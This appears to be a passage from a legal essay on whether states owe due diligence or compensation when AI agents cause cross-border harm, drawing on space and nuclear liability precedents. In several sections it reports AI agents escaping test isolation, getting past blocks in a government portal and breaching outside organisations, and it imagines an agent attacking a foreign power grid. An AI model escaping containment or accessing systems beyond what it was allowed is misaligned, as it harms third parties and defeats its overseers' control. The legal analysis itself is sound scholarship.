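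In a paper for Just Security, the Partnership on AI claims only that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care over AI agents. On that view, a home state would have to guard against both malfunction and misuse, and the duty would protect foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign governments.

Coco and Dias are more confident. They treat due diligence as a standard found in a "patchwork" of obligations, including human rights law and the laws of war, so nobody has to prove that a new rule exists for AI. Two of these obligations matter most to B, which would be wise to rely on both. Under the *Corfu Channel* rule, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. B would not have to show a minimum amount of damage, but would have to show that the home state knew or should have known of the acts. Under the no-harm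 rule, which derives from *Trail Smelter*, the harm must be significant, but it can come from a lawful activity. A risk is enough to trigger the duty, because a diligent state keeps up with new technology and its dangers.

They write that a state breaches the no-harm rule only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim, which seems wrong. This fits poorly with the Costa Rican road case, where the court found a breach without proof of significant harm. It also makes due diligence look like a different kind of obligation, a duty to pay after every accident whether or not the government was careless.

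### Software, data and physical harm

The strongest cases concern ships, fumes and mines. The Commission limited its prevention articles to activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. A would argue that commands sent over the internet are nothing like smoke drifting across a border. B could answer that the physical consequences were 2,000 deaths and a grid that stopped working. That answer is convincing if one looks at the damage rather than how it crossed the border.

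The International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only harm caused through physical consequences, so they would not help a state whose government had lost only data. Coco and Dias believe that the no-harm rule covers at least some non-physical harm. They point out that the Commission chose its limit for practical reasons, and that states and experts have discussed losses such as anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. Those losses still arise from a physical danger. A better example is a telecommunications treaty that obliges states to prevent electrical equipment from disrupting other members' installations, but that duty is specific to the treaty. The evidence for a general duty to prevent data theft is thin.

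Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Finland and the Netherlands have said that it does. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts through computer networks, but listed this as a voluntary norm. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the practice among states, and the belief that they are legally bound, needed to establish a general obligation of due diligence. Britain has expressed similar doubts.

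The American position is hard to reconcile with *Corfu Channel*. The court called the duty a general principle and did not confine it to the sea, and general law normally applies to new technologies. But customary law depends on what states do and accept as binding. If the home state of the most advanced AI companies rejects the duty, the harmed country can't treat it as settled law.

### Entry into a network without damage

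B would have an easier case under the *Corfu Channel* rule than Australia would have had after the Medicare breach. The rule applies to acts contrary to another state's rights, and governments disagree on whether merely entering a computer network violates those rights. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three main positions on this question.

France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by one state to another's networks violates sovereignty. Japan and most Western states accept sovereignty as a binding rule but look for physical damage, loss of function or interference with government work as signs of a violation. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study by legal experts, takes the same approach. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on coercive intervention in another country's affairs.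 The United States has said only that a cyber operation may be unlawful "in certain circumstances".

These differences reflect both what governments want to do and what they fear. A country with skilled hackers can spy more freely if entering a foreign system is lawful in itself, while a country that is mainly a target benefits from a strict rule against it. Kurosaki argues that AI will make the strict rule more attractive even to major cyber powers. A thief who copies a model's weights may cause no physical damage and leave the original working normally, yet the owner can never get the copy back.

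Kurosaki reports that the law is moving towards the French and African view. The number of governments that support it may be growing, but he also acknowledges that customary law is not decided by majority vote. The United States and Britain carry out many of the operations that a strict rule would forbid, so their resistance is good evidence against a settled rule.

If an American government agency had done what OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare portal, it would have violated Australia's sovereignty, on the African Union's view, as soon as it got past the blocks. Under the *Tallinn Manual* it probably wouldn't have, since the portal kept working and the agent left only a small test file. OpenAI is not a state, so Australia would also have needed to show that the United States had knowingly tolerated such intrusions from its territory. These doubts largely disappear in the grid case, because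 a state operation that killed 2,000 people would be unlawful on almost any view.

### Unpredictable agents and constructive knowledge

The Partnership on AI's paper concedes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms and not for AI agents' "perhaps unpredictable actions", a point A would certainly quote. If the company's engineers didn't expect the model to attack a power grid, A could ask why a regulator should have.

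Coco and Dias argue that governments already know AI can fail in situations it wasn't trained for. In their example, companies in state A use facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B that the software wasn't trained to recognise, and state A should have known that this could violate the rights of state B and its people. They also think that even a slight chance of error demands the utmost care when AI controls power systems, particularly in nuclear facilities.

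The facial recognition example works because the defect is specific. General awareness that AI sometimes fails is much less informative. If it were enough, every government would have constructive knowledge of every AI accident, and the knowledge requirement would have no effect. Albania lost its case because it must have known of mines in a particular strait, not because everyone knows that mines are dangerous.

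B needs to show something in between, that A at least had reason to expect agents in such tests to enter outside systems. It does not need to show that A could have predicted which commands the model would send to the grid. Reports of earlier break-ins by similar agents would give A that reason, as would a warning from the company's own testers if A had required the company to pass such warnings on.

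### Precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) try to reduce the need to prove what a government could foresee. They write about AI that might wipe out humanity, but much of their reasoning also applies to smaller disasters. They start from the precautionary principle. In its best-known form, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, because treaties and courts have also applied it to food, chemicals and public health.

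Druzin and colleagues also cite the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate dangerous activities near people's homes, such as running a waste site or a reservoir. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must address reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, a state may also be responsible for harm to people abroad that originates in its territory. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI despite the disagreement about how dangerous it is.

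Druzin and colleagues also cite much of the legal authority against their position. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body wrote that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation outside environmental law. In *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice refused to let precaution reverse the burden of proof. When police fail to protect someone from a violent criminal, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether they knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. Druzin and colleagues consider this test too narrow for risks to society at large, and the cases on dangerous activities support them. *Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about rising seas, gives them weaker support. The Human Rights Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away, but it found violations of other rights, not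 of the right to life.

The right to life would also be hard to use against the two leading AI powers. The United States has ratified the main treaty but denies that it applies outside American territory, and China has signed but not ratified it. The Committee's interpretations bind neither country.

Some critics think precaution would be bad policy even if it were law. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that regulation would sacrifice sure benefits to prevent speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This reply is fair for the most extreme risks, but it does not justify their further suggestion that governments should keep an AI product off the market until its possible harms are fully understood,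 because no developer could meet that standard.

The climate opinion supports a more modest use of precaution. The International Court of Justice treats precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires, and agrees that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The court was discussing the environment, but it would be odd if officials could ignore similar indications of danger to a power grid. On this view, A can't excuse its inaction by citing disagreement among experts, though B still has to show there were indications for A to notice.

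### Variants 1 and 2 compared

B's case is strongest in variant 2. The regulator had a specific warning, the possible harm was enormous and the test had not begun. The regulator could have ordered the company to wait, or to disconnect the test machines from the internet. Disconnection would have cost the $5 million assumed earlier, so even a small chance of the blackout would have justified the order. The British government was in a similar position in 1862, although it did at least try to detain the *Alabama* eventually. A would very probably be in breach if a tribunal accepted that the duty covers software.

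State A could defend itself if its regulator had responded to the warning by commissioning an independent check and imposing precautions that experts considered adequate, because due diligence allows for honest mistakes. Its case would be much weaker if an official had filed the warning without acting on it, or if the government had wanted the company to stay ahead of foreign competitors.

In variant 1, nobody in A's government knew of the danger, so B has to prove that the government should have known. If the blackout had happened in 2020, when hardly anyone had seen an AI agent break into a computer system, A would almost certainly not be in breach. If it happened after several public incidents, B could argue that A should have required developers to report dangerous behaviour and submit high-risk tests for review. A government that creates no way of learning about a known type of danger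 can't rely entirely on its ignorance as a defence. But if A had these requirements and the company lied to the government, A would probably have done enough.

To get compensation, B must also show that prevention would have worked. Bosnia's claim for compensation from Serbia failed on this point. But Serbia could only have put pressure on an army in another country, whereas A's regulator could give orders to a company on its own territory. In variant 2, B can therefore make a good case that an order to stop would have prevented the blackout. The causal chain is longer in variant 1, where B must show that a better system would have uncovered the danger in time and that officials would then have acted on it.

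A tribunal might shift the burden of proof from B to A. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million. For one region that Uganda had occupied, the court made Uganda prove that its lack of vigilance had not caused the damage. Occupation gives an army unusual control over a place, so the ruling does not automatically apply to regulators. B could still argue for the same shift where A and its company hold nearly all the evidence.

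### What the United States knew and did in 2026

Australia would have a weak claim against the United States over the Medicare breach. The harm was slight, and a tribunal would judge American officials by what they could have known on 18 June. They were already worried about AI and hacking, since the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic six days earlier to suspend two models. Kurosaki mentions an executive order from that month that told federal agencies to prioritize defending AI systems against cyberattacks. Kurosaki also mentions a warning that month from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, that AI would transform hacking within "months, not years". But these steps mostly concerned hostile people and governments, rather than the risk that a company's own test agent might break into a foreign server.

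The public evidence changed in July, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of concern in its own rules on hacking ability. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, of which the United States is a permanent member, on AI's risks (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*). The news about Medicare came a day later.

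After that, the American government could not plausibly claim ignorance of the general danger, though it might still have known nothing about a particular test, as in variant 1. Its capacity to act is also hard to dispute, because Anthropic switched off its models within hours of the June order. The order's doubtful legal basis is a weak defence, because the *Alabama* arbitrators rejected Britain's argument that its own laws were inadequate.

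The United States has few binding rules on AI. As Druzin and colleagues note, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. California later adopted a milder law, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. A loss of control counts as critical only if it causes death or injury, so the authorities may never hear of a quiet intrusion into a foreign website. New York's law on advanced models takes effect in January 2027. International law treats state laws as conduct of the United States, so they help its defence even though the federal government did not pass them.

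The main federal response to the events of the summer was a voluntary White House accord that nobody can enforce in court. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

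If an American company's test caused the blackout in B in November 2026, B would argue that the US government knew such agents escape, had the power to stop them and chose to rely on promises. To protect the climate, the International Court of Justice expects states to have a national system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and B would say that a voluntary accord falls far short of this. B could add that the United States has more money and technical expertise than almost any other country, so a tribunal should expect more from it.

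The United States would first deny that due diligence binds it in cyberspace. If that failed, it would say it had responded within months to a new danger that had not yet killed anyone. States may choose their own means of prevention, and a voluntary scheme can count as reasonable if companies follow it. The climate judges could set a strict standard because decades of research had established the danger beyond dispute, and AI has no comparable body of evidence. The United States could also argue that hasty legislation might protect nobody.

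B's case is persuasive on what the United States knew and could have done, but weaker on timing, because even a diligent government needs more than a few months to write good safety rules for a new technology. That would not excuse a failure to take emergency steps, such as ordering companies to suspend their most dangerous tests until someone had checked the safeguards. The excuse also becomes less convincing with each month that the government leaves it to the companies to contain such tests.

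B might prove a breach and still not get compensation. OpenAI meant the July test to be isolated, but its agents got out. The United States could therefore argue that a law requiring isolation would have made no difference. B would need evidence that an independent inspector would have found the way out, or that a cautious regulator would not have allowed the test.

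## Making a state pay without fault

If A's government took every reasonable precaution, as it may have done in variant 1 of the grid case, it has breached no duty and owes B nothing under the rules on state responsibility. The company can pay $10 billion of the $40 billion in losses, and the victims bear the rest. States can cover such losses by agreeing in advance who will pay for certain accidents, whether or not anyone did wrong. They have agreed that the state itself pays for accidents in space flight. For nuclear accidents, the plant's operator pays first, and some countries add public money.

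### Payment without a breach

A state responsible for a breach must stop it and pay compensation. Where a treaty imposes liability for a lawful but dangerous activity, B has to prove only that the activity caused the damage, and A must pay but may continue the activity. In an early draft, the International Law Commission explained that a state may owe compensation for an activity that remains lawful, and that the victim should not have to bear the entire loss.

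The difference matters politically because admitting a breach invites claims from other victims and gives the government's opponents at home an accusation to use. A government that is liable without fault can pay without saying whether it did wrong. States sometimes pay voluntarily after military accidents for the same reason, but under a treaty, refusing to pay would itself be a breach. The disadvantage for B is that it may get the money without the apology or policy change that its voters want more.

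B would almost certainly need a treaty to claim from A in variant 1, although some lawyers think that a general duty to pay already exists. Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) starts from the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea. The attack destroyed thousands of computers, yet it was hard to say which rule of international law it had broken. Walton argues that states have a customary duty to prevent and redress serious cross-border harm, and that liability under it arises from the harm itself. B would not need a treaty if that were settled law, but the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) note that existing schemes make states liable "essentially" only for activities in outer space.

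### The Space Liability Convention

Under the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Space Liability Convention), the launching state pays for the damage. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If the Italian government buys a launch from an American company in Florida, both Italy and the United States are launching states, even though a private company built and launched the rocket.

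A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The state can reduce what it owes only by showing that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, and it loses this defence if its own activity violated international law. When one state's satellite damages another's in orbit, the claimant must prove fault. The usual justification is that both satellite owners chose to take part in a risky activity, while people on the ground did not.

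States that launch together are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If two states' satellites collide and the wreckage hits a third country, that country can also claim the full amount from either state. The two states then divide the compensation according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

A claim goes through these steps:

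1. The injured state presents its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. It need not try the launching state's courts first.
2. If the two sides have not settled within a year of receiving notice that the claim is fully documented, either can demand a claims commission.
3. Each side appoints one member and they choose a chair together. The UN Secretary-General can appoint the chair if they disagree, and the chair decides alone if one side refuses to appoint its member.
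4. The commission decides whether compensation is due and how much, and publishes its reasons. Its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

The convention sets no cap on compensation, which must restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the accident. No state has used the claims commission, so nobody knows whether a launching state would pay a very large award that was only a recommendation.

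### Cosmos 954

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, in September 1977. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Nobody was hurt, but some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Canadian soldiers and nuclear officials, with American help, searched for the debris until October.

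The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada left out interest, the American costs, and what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. A claim like this requires good accounts, which Australia did not have after the Medicare breach.

In its statement of claim, reproduced in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) in JAXA's space law collection, Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that the search had limited the damage. It also argued that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty merely by entering, which Schwartz and Berlin consider an extremely weak argument. Finally, Canada argued that absolute liability had become a general principle for highly dangerous activities. That principle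 would help B, but the Commission's remark about outer space almost three decades later suggests that states never accepted it.

Canada and the Soviet Union negotiated three times in 1980 and signed a protocol on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. The protocol does not mention liability, fault or the 1972 convention, so Canada could present the money as compensation under the convention while the Soviet Union could say it had conceded nothing.

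Canada recovered half of its claim, which was about a fifth of its costs, more than three years after the crash. The facts were also unusually favourable, because Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs and C$3 million was a trivial sum for a superpower.

### The nuclear conventions

Most nuclear liability treaties direct all claims to the company that runs the plant, a rule lawyers call channelling. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to all. Under both, the operator is liable without fault and must carry insurance or other financial security. Victims therefore know whom to sue, but they cannot sue the supplier of a faulty valve. They normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened.

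Tran describes three layers of compensation under the Paris Convention and its Brussels supplement. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the country where the plant stands adds €500 million, and the member countries together add €300 million. The Vienna Convention lets each country set its own limit above a minimum.

The United States created its own scheme with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, because private companies would not build reactors while they faced unlimited claims. At first the federal government promised to cover losses above the private insurance. Today, if the damage from an accident exceeds the reactor's own insurance, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute. The insurance and these contributions together provide roughly $16 billion.

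Suttenberg (2016) imagines a severe accident at a privately owned French plant that contaminates Germany's Black Forest. Under the conventions, Germany would claim against the operator, but it is much less clear who would pay for an expensive clean-up once the operator's money had run out. According to Tran, when governments drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that channelling liability to the operator was unfair because it can let a careless supplier escape while a careful operator pays.

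### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1987) reports that Italian farmers said they were losing $3.3 million a day and that the West German government thought its country's damage might reach billions. West Germany demanded payment, Sweden studied a lawsuit, and an Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union in an Italian court for $730, but no state ever brought a formal claim.

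One reason was that the Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear convention. Russia signed the Vienna Convention only in May 1996, according to the environmental group Bellona (2005). Lawyers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* thought the *Corfu Channel*, *Trail Smelter* and Cosmos 954 cases differed too much from Chernobyl to give other countries much hope of compensation, though some thought Moscow might pay to improve its image.

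Other countries had a respectable case that the Soviet Union had broken the law, so the lack of a treaty does not fully explain the silence. The state ran the plant, the operators had violated Soviet safety rules during an experiment, and Moscow had not warned its neighbours promptly. But no international court had jurisdiction without Soviet consent. Much of the loss came from bans on food, and Moscow could also have argued that other governments had set their radiation limits too low.

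Some governments worried about what they might owe others. Britain's agriculture minister said the government was considering a claim, but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might use the precedent to claim for acid rain from Britain. Countries with their own reactors had a similar reason for caution. Several governments compensated their own farmers instead. States later agreed on a treaty requiring early warning of nuclear accidents and, in 1988, a protocol linking the Paris and Vienna systems.

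Comparing Chernobyl with Cosmos 954 suggests that a treaty helps a harmed state get paid, but the amounts at stake were also very different. The space convention gave Canada a claim that Moscow could hardly reject outright, though Moscow might have found a reason to if the bill had been a thousand times larger.

### The 2006 principles

The International Law Commission tried to draw general rules from schemes like these. Its 2006 principles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant cross-border harm, including a small chance of disaster. Under them, each state should ensure that victims get prompt and adequate compensation. It should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance, and arrange for an industry fund, the state or both to pay if the operator's money runs out.

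The principles are not binding. The General Assembly annexed them to a resolution adopted without a vote in December 2006, according to a United Nations (2006) library record. They do not set the state's share of compensation. They also do not replace claims for breach, so B could still accuse A of failing to prevent the blackout. Like the Commission's articles on prevention, they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, so A could raise the same objection about commands sent over the internet.

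### What would count as a launch or an operator

The space and nuclear schemes work partly because officials can identify a specific event or place. Companies and governments carry out only a few hundred orbital launches a year, and these are easy to observe. The world has a little over 400 working power reactors, each with a licensed operator and a known location.

For AI, a "launch" could mean training a model, releasing it or starting a particular run. In variant 1 the company both trained and ran the model in A, so A would be the launching state under any of these definitions. If the company had rented servers in C for the test, C would resemble a country that lets a foreign rocket launch from its spaceport. B could then claim the whole $40 billion from C, so before allowing such tests, C would be wise to make A promise to reimburse it.

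The distinction between ground and orbit could also apply to AI. Hospital patients in B are like people under a falling satellite, because they took no part in the activity. Two firms whose trading agents ruin each other are more like two satellite owners, so it would be fair to make the claimant prove fault. But the space convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. That covers the deaths and the burnt-out transformers in B, but perhaps not a shop's lost sales. The definition would give Australia little or nothing for the Medicare breach, in which the agent damaged no property.

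The nuclear model fits a developer that runs its own system, in a test or as an online service. A government could license the few companies that train the most powerful models, and an insurer could inspect them. Tran doubts that channelling can work for AI, because so many firms contribute to a finished system and a small start-up could not bear the liability. Tran is too pessimistic about in-house tests, where the developer is an obvious party to hold liable, but the problem is serious once other firms have built on a model.

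Published weights, as in variant 4, are much harder to fit into either model. Anyone can copy them, nobody has to register the copies, and the developer can't switch them off. If publication counts as the launch, A must pay for whatever strangers do with the weights for years afterwards. If each run counts as a launch, C must pay for the conduct of someone its officials may never have heard of. The 2006 principles, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), define the operator as whoever is "in command or control" of the activity when the incident occurs. In variant 4, that is the person in C who altered and ran the model, and that person almost certainly couldn't pay $40 billion.

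A closer nuclear parallel for stolen weights is the original Vienna Convention, which keeps an operator liable for stolen nuclear material for up to 20 years after the theft. A similar rule would make the developer in variant 5 pay and give it a strong reason to guard its weights. Stolen weights are harder to recover than stolen uranium, however, because the thieves in D can make any number of copies.

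A levy might work better for both variants. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into an international fund for tanker spills. The fund can compensate victims who show that the oil came from a tanker, even if nobody identifies the ship. Similarly, developers could pay into a fund whenever they published a powerful model, and B's victims would have to prove which model caused the blackout but not who ran it. Developers who give their models away would dislike the levy, and it would fail if they could publish from a country outside the scheme.

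### Lessons from insurance

Tran compares nuclear liability with schemes for vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization and its partners ran a programme that compensated people for serious vaccine injuries without proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. A similar programme would help families in B. But Tran sees much less reason to spend public money on compensation for AI harm, because governments wanted everyone to take the vaccines, while companies build AI largely for their own profit. The exception would be a project in which the government is deeply involved, as in variant 3. Tran expects a workable system to combine several of these methods, but proposes no particular design.

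*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) makes a more specific proposal, modeled on nuclear power liability. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. They would also have to buy insurance, and the premiums would make them pay for a remote risk now. Like Weil, Trout worries about companies that can't pay for the worst outcome, and adds that the fastest-moving companies are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger.

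Trout also expects insurers to make companies safer, as they did in the nuclear industry. American nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. The mutual insurer that covers many plants also requires its members to join the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In one case, after its warnings went unheeded, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

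The nuclear record is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed to it, because a powerful public regulator also oversees the plants. Reactors also change little over decades, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model within months. An insurer would need staff who could test new models about as well as the developer can, and such people are scarce and expensive.

### A layered scheme for the grid case

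Suppose A, B and most other countries have joined a scheme with four layers, each of which pays only when the one before it is exhausted:

- The developer's compulsory insurance pays the first $5 billion.
- An industry pool pays the next $10 billion. Ten developers, including the one that caused the blackout, each contribute $1 billion after the accident.
- A, as the home state, pays the next $15 billion.
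- A common fund pays the last $10 billion. Members contribute according to their share of the world's AI computing power, of which A has 50%, B has 2% and the others have 48%.

The developer still has $10 billion, half from insurance and half its own. In the table's last column, A may recover some of its money from a reckless developer. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Who bears the loss | No scheme | Four layers | Four layers, and A recovers from the developer |
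|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and its insurer | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Nine other developers | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Other members | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Victims in B | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The families and businesses in B no longer have to absorb $30 billion, and they don't have to prove carelessness or pursue the developer's assets abroad. But A's taxpayers bear the largest share. If A paid nothing, the victims would get only $20 billion, and A would be breaking its treaty promise even if it had been entirely careful before the accident.

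In variant 4, the result depends on how the treaty treats published weights. If publication releases the developer, the industry pool and A from their duties, only the common fund pays, and the victims get $10 billion.

### Subsidies and caps

A scheme like this can encourage companies to take risks at public expense. Tran warns that states could end up covering the losses while the companies keep the profits. With the four layers and no right of recovery, the developer and its insurer pay $6 billion for a disaster that would otherwise have cost them $10 billion. Letting A recover from a reckless developer removes that $4 billion saving, but taxpayers and the other members still bear about $20 billion of losses.

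Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, replies that governments already carry this risk, because they cannot credibly promise to abandon victims or a vital industry after a disaster. Charging for that protection beforehand is better. If the test had a 1% chance of causing the blackout, A's $20 billion exposure would justify a fee of $200 million. A fee encourages safety only if it is lower for a safer test. The American nuclear scheme set the government's fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so running a plant more carefully did not reduce the fee.

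To set a better fee, Trout would ask experts, including the developers, how likely various disasters are. Each expert would also predict the others' answers, and experts would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory this makes honesty the best strategy if respondents expect most others to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's own estimate when it calculates that company's fee. Even honest experts can be wrong about a kind of disaster that has never happened. If they put the chance at 0.1%, the fee falls to $20 million, and at 10% it rises to $2 billion.

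Caps are another weakness. The three European nuclear layers total €1.5 billion, roughly 4% of the losses in the grid case. Japan required the operator of the Fukushima plant to insure it for ¥120 billion, but compensation for the 2011 accident has since passed ¥10 trillion. The victims received most of that money only because Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability and the government kept the company solvent.

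Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so a cap well above the company's own wealth, backed by insurance, leaves them better off. Trout also doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them scale back their activity. Scaling back may be right if the activity could cause more than $200 billion in damage. Victims could still receive more than the developer's cap if a treaty made the home state pay everything above the industry's share. The space convention offers a precedent, since it already imposes unlimited liability on launching states.

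### Why a home state would join

The countries with the most advanced AI companies would pay the most, so they have a reason to stay out. China operates many reactors but belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna nuclear liability system. Tran thinks competition between the United States and China would make a joint AI scheme particularly hard to negotiate, because each could see liability as a burden on its own companies.

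Yet the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Space Liability Convention during the Cold War. Each could be a victim as well as a launcher, and neither expected large bills. An American or Chinese AI agent could damage the other country's grid too, so a similar treaty would give both countries some protection, although the possible bills are now far larger. A treaty can also protect a country's companies. The United States belongs to a newer nuclear compensation treaty, partly because its manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits after accidents abroad. An AI treaty could likewise send claims against developers to a single court and cap their liability at a known amount. Countries such as B could press others to join by admitting only models from member states.

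A settled scheme might also make retaliation less likely. B's government could tell angry voters that money was arriving under an agreed procedure, and A could pay without admitting a wrong. If retaliation by B would cost A $100 billion, and the scheme lowered the chance of it by 20 percentage points, A would save an expected $20 billion, as much as it pays in the grid case.

There is little direct historical evidence for this hope. Canada does not seem to have considered retaliating over Cosmos 954, and other countries did not retaliate over Chernobyl even though Moscow paid them nothing. Payment is also unlikely to satisfy B if its leaders believe A attacked on purpose. A scheme could therefore require A and the developer to hand over the test logs as soon as B makes a claim. In the first days after a blackout, the logs might be better evidence than the money that it was an accident.

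## What an injured state may lawfully do in return

No such scheme exists for AI, so after the blackout B's government would have to choose its own response. It could protest, take unfriendly but lawful steps, suspend some of its obligations to A, act against an emergency or use force in self-defence. More severe responses generally have to meet stricter legal conditions. Most of these conditions depend on whether A has broken an obligation and whether the agent is still doing damage.

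### Protest, claims and retorsion

B can protest without proving anything. If it wants reparation, it should send A a formal claim that sets out what A must stop doing and what reparation it wants. A state that behaves for years as if it had dropped a claim can lose it. B will also need the claim if it wants to take countermeasures.

Retorsion is an unfriendly response that breaks no rule. The International Law Commission (2001) explained in a draft of its commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility that retorsion can include limits on diplomatic contact, embargoes and the end of voluntary aid, whatever the motive. B could therefore use it in variant 1 of the grid case, where A has broken no rule, even if B's aim were to punish A.

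B could expel A's diplomats, call off a summit or refuse licences to A's AI companies, provided no treaty forbids it. If B had promised in a trade agreement to admit A's software, for example, a ban would break that promise unless an exception applied.

After the Sony hack, President Obama promised a proportionate response, and in January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on North Korean officials and organisations. Walton notes that part of North Korea's internet also seems to have gone offline, though nobody knows who was responsible. If an American agency caused the outage, whether it acted lawfully depends on the unsettled question of when a network operation violates sovereignty.

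Retorsion is safe but often weak. Kurosaki observes that sanctions and criminal charges penalize after the event and do not protect the victim's systems. Allies can each impose sanctions under their own law, but these parallel sanctions do not amount to a shared finding that A broke international law, which the allies would need for any joint response that goes beyond retorsion.

### The conditions for countermeasures

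With a countermeasure, B stops performing an obligation that it owes A, in order to make A stop a breach or repair the damage. Articles 49 to 53 set these conditions:

- A must actually have broken an obligation to B.
- B must aim to make A comply, not to punish it.
- B may suspend only obligations that it owes to A, although private companies may lose business as a side effect.
- The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
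- It must be in proportion to the injury, considering the seriousness of the breach and the rights involved.
- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, the humanitarian bans on reprisals or other rules that allow no exception. B must also respect A's embassies and diplomats and any agreed procedure for settling the dispute.
- B must first demand that A comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. It can take urgent steps to preserve its rights before giving notice.
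- B must end the measure once A has complied. It must suspend it earlier if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless A obstructs the proceedings.

Article 54 leaves open whether other states may take countermeasures on B's behalf.

The *Naulilaa* award shows how easily a state can fail these tests after an accident. In October 1914, while Portugal was neutral in the First World War, a party of Germans crossed from German South West Africa into Portuguese Angola. At the post of Naulilaa, misunderstandings made worse by a poor interpreter led Portuguese soldiers to shoot three of the Germans dead. German troops then attacked several Portuguese posts. In 1928 arbitrators held Germany liable. They found that Portugal had not broken international law, that Germany had not first asked for redress, and that the attacks were out of all proportion to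 the incident. Today such attacks would be unlawful simply because they used force.

*Naulilaa* is a useful precedent for variant 1. Portugal's own soldiers had killed the Germans, but the arbitrators found no breach because the deaths resulted from a misunderstanding. B would have a weaker case against A than Germany had against Portugal, because a private company caused the accident.

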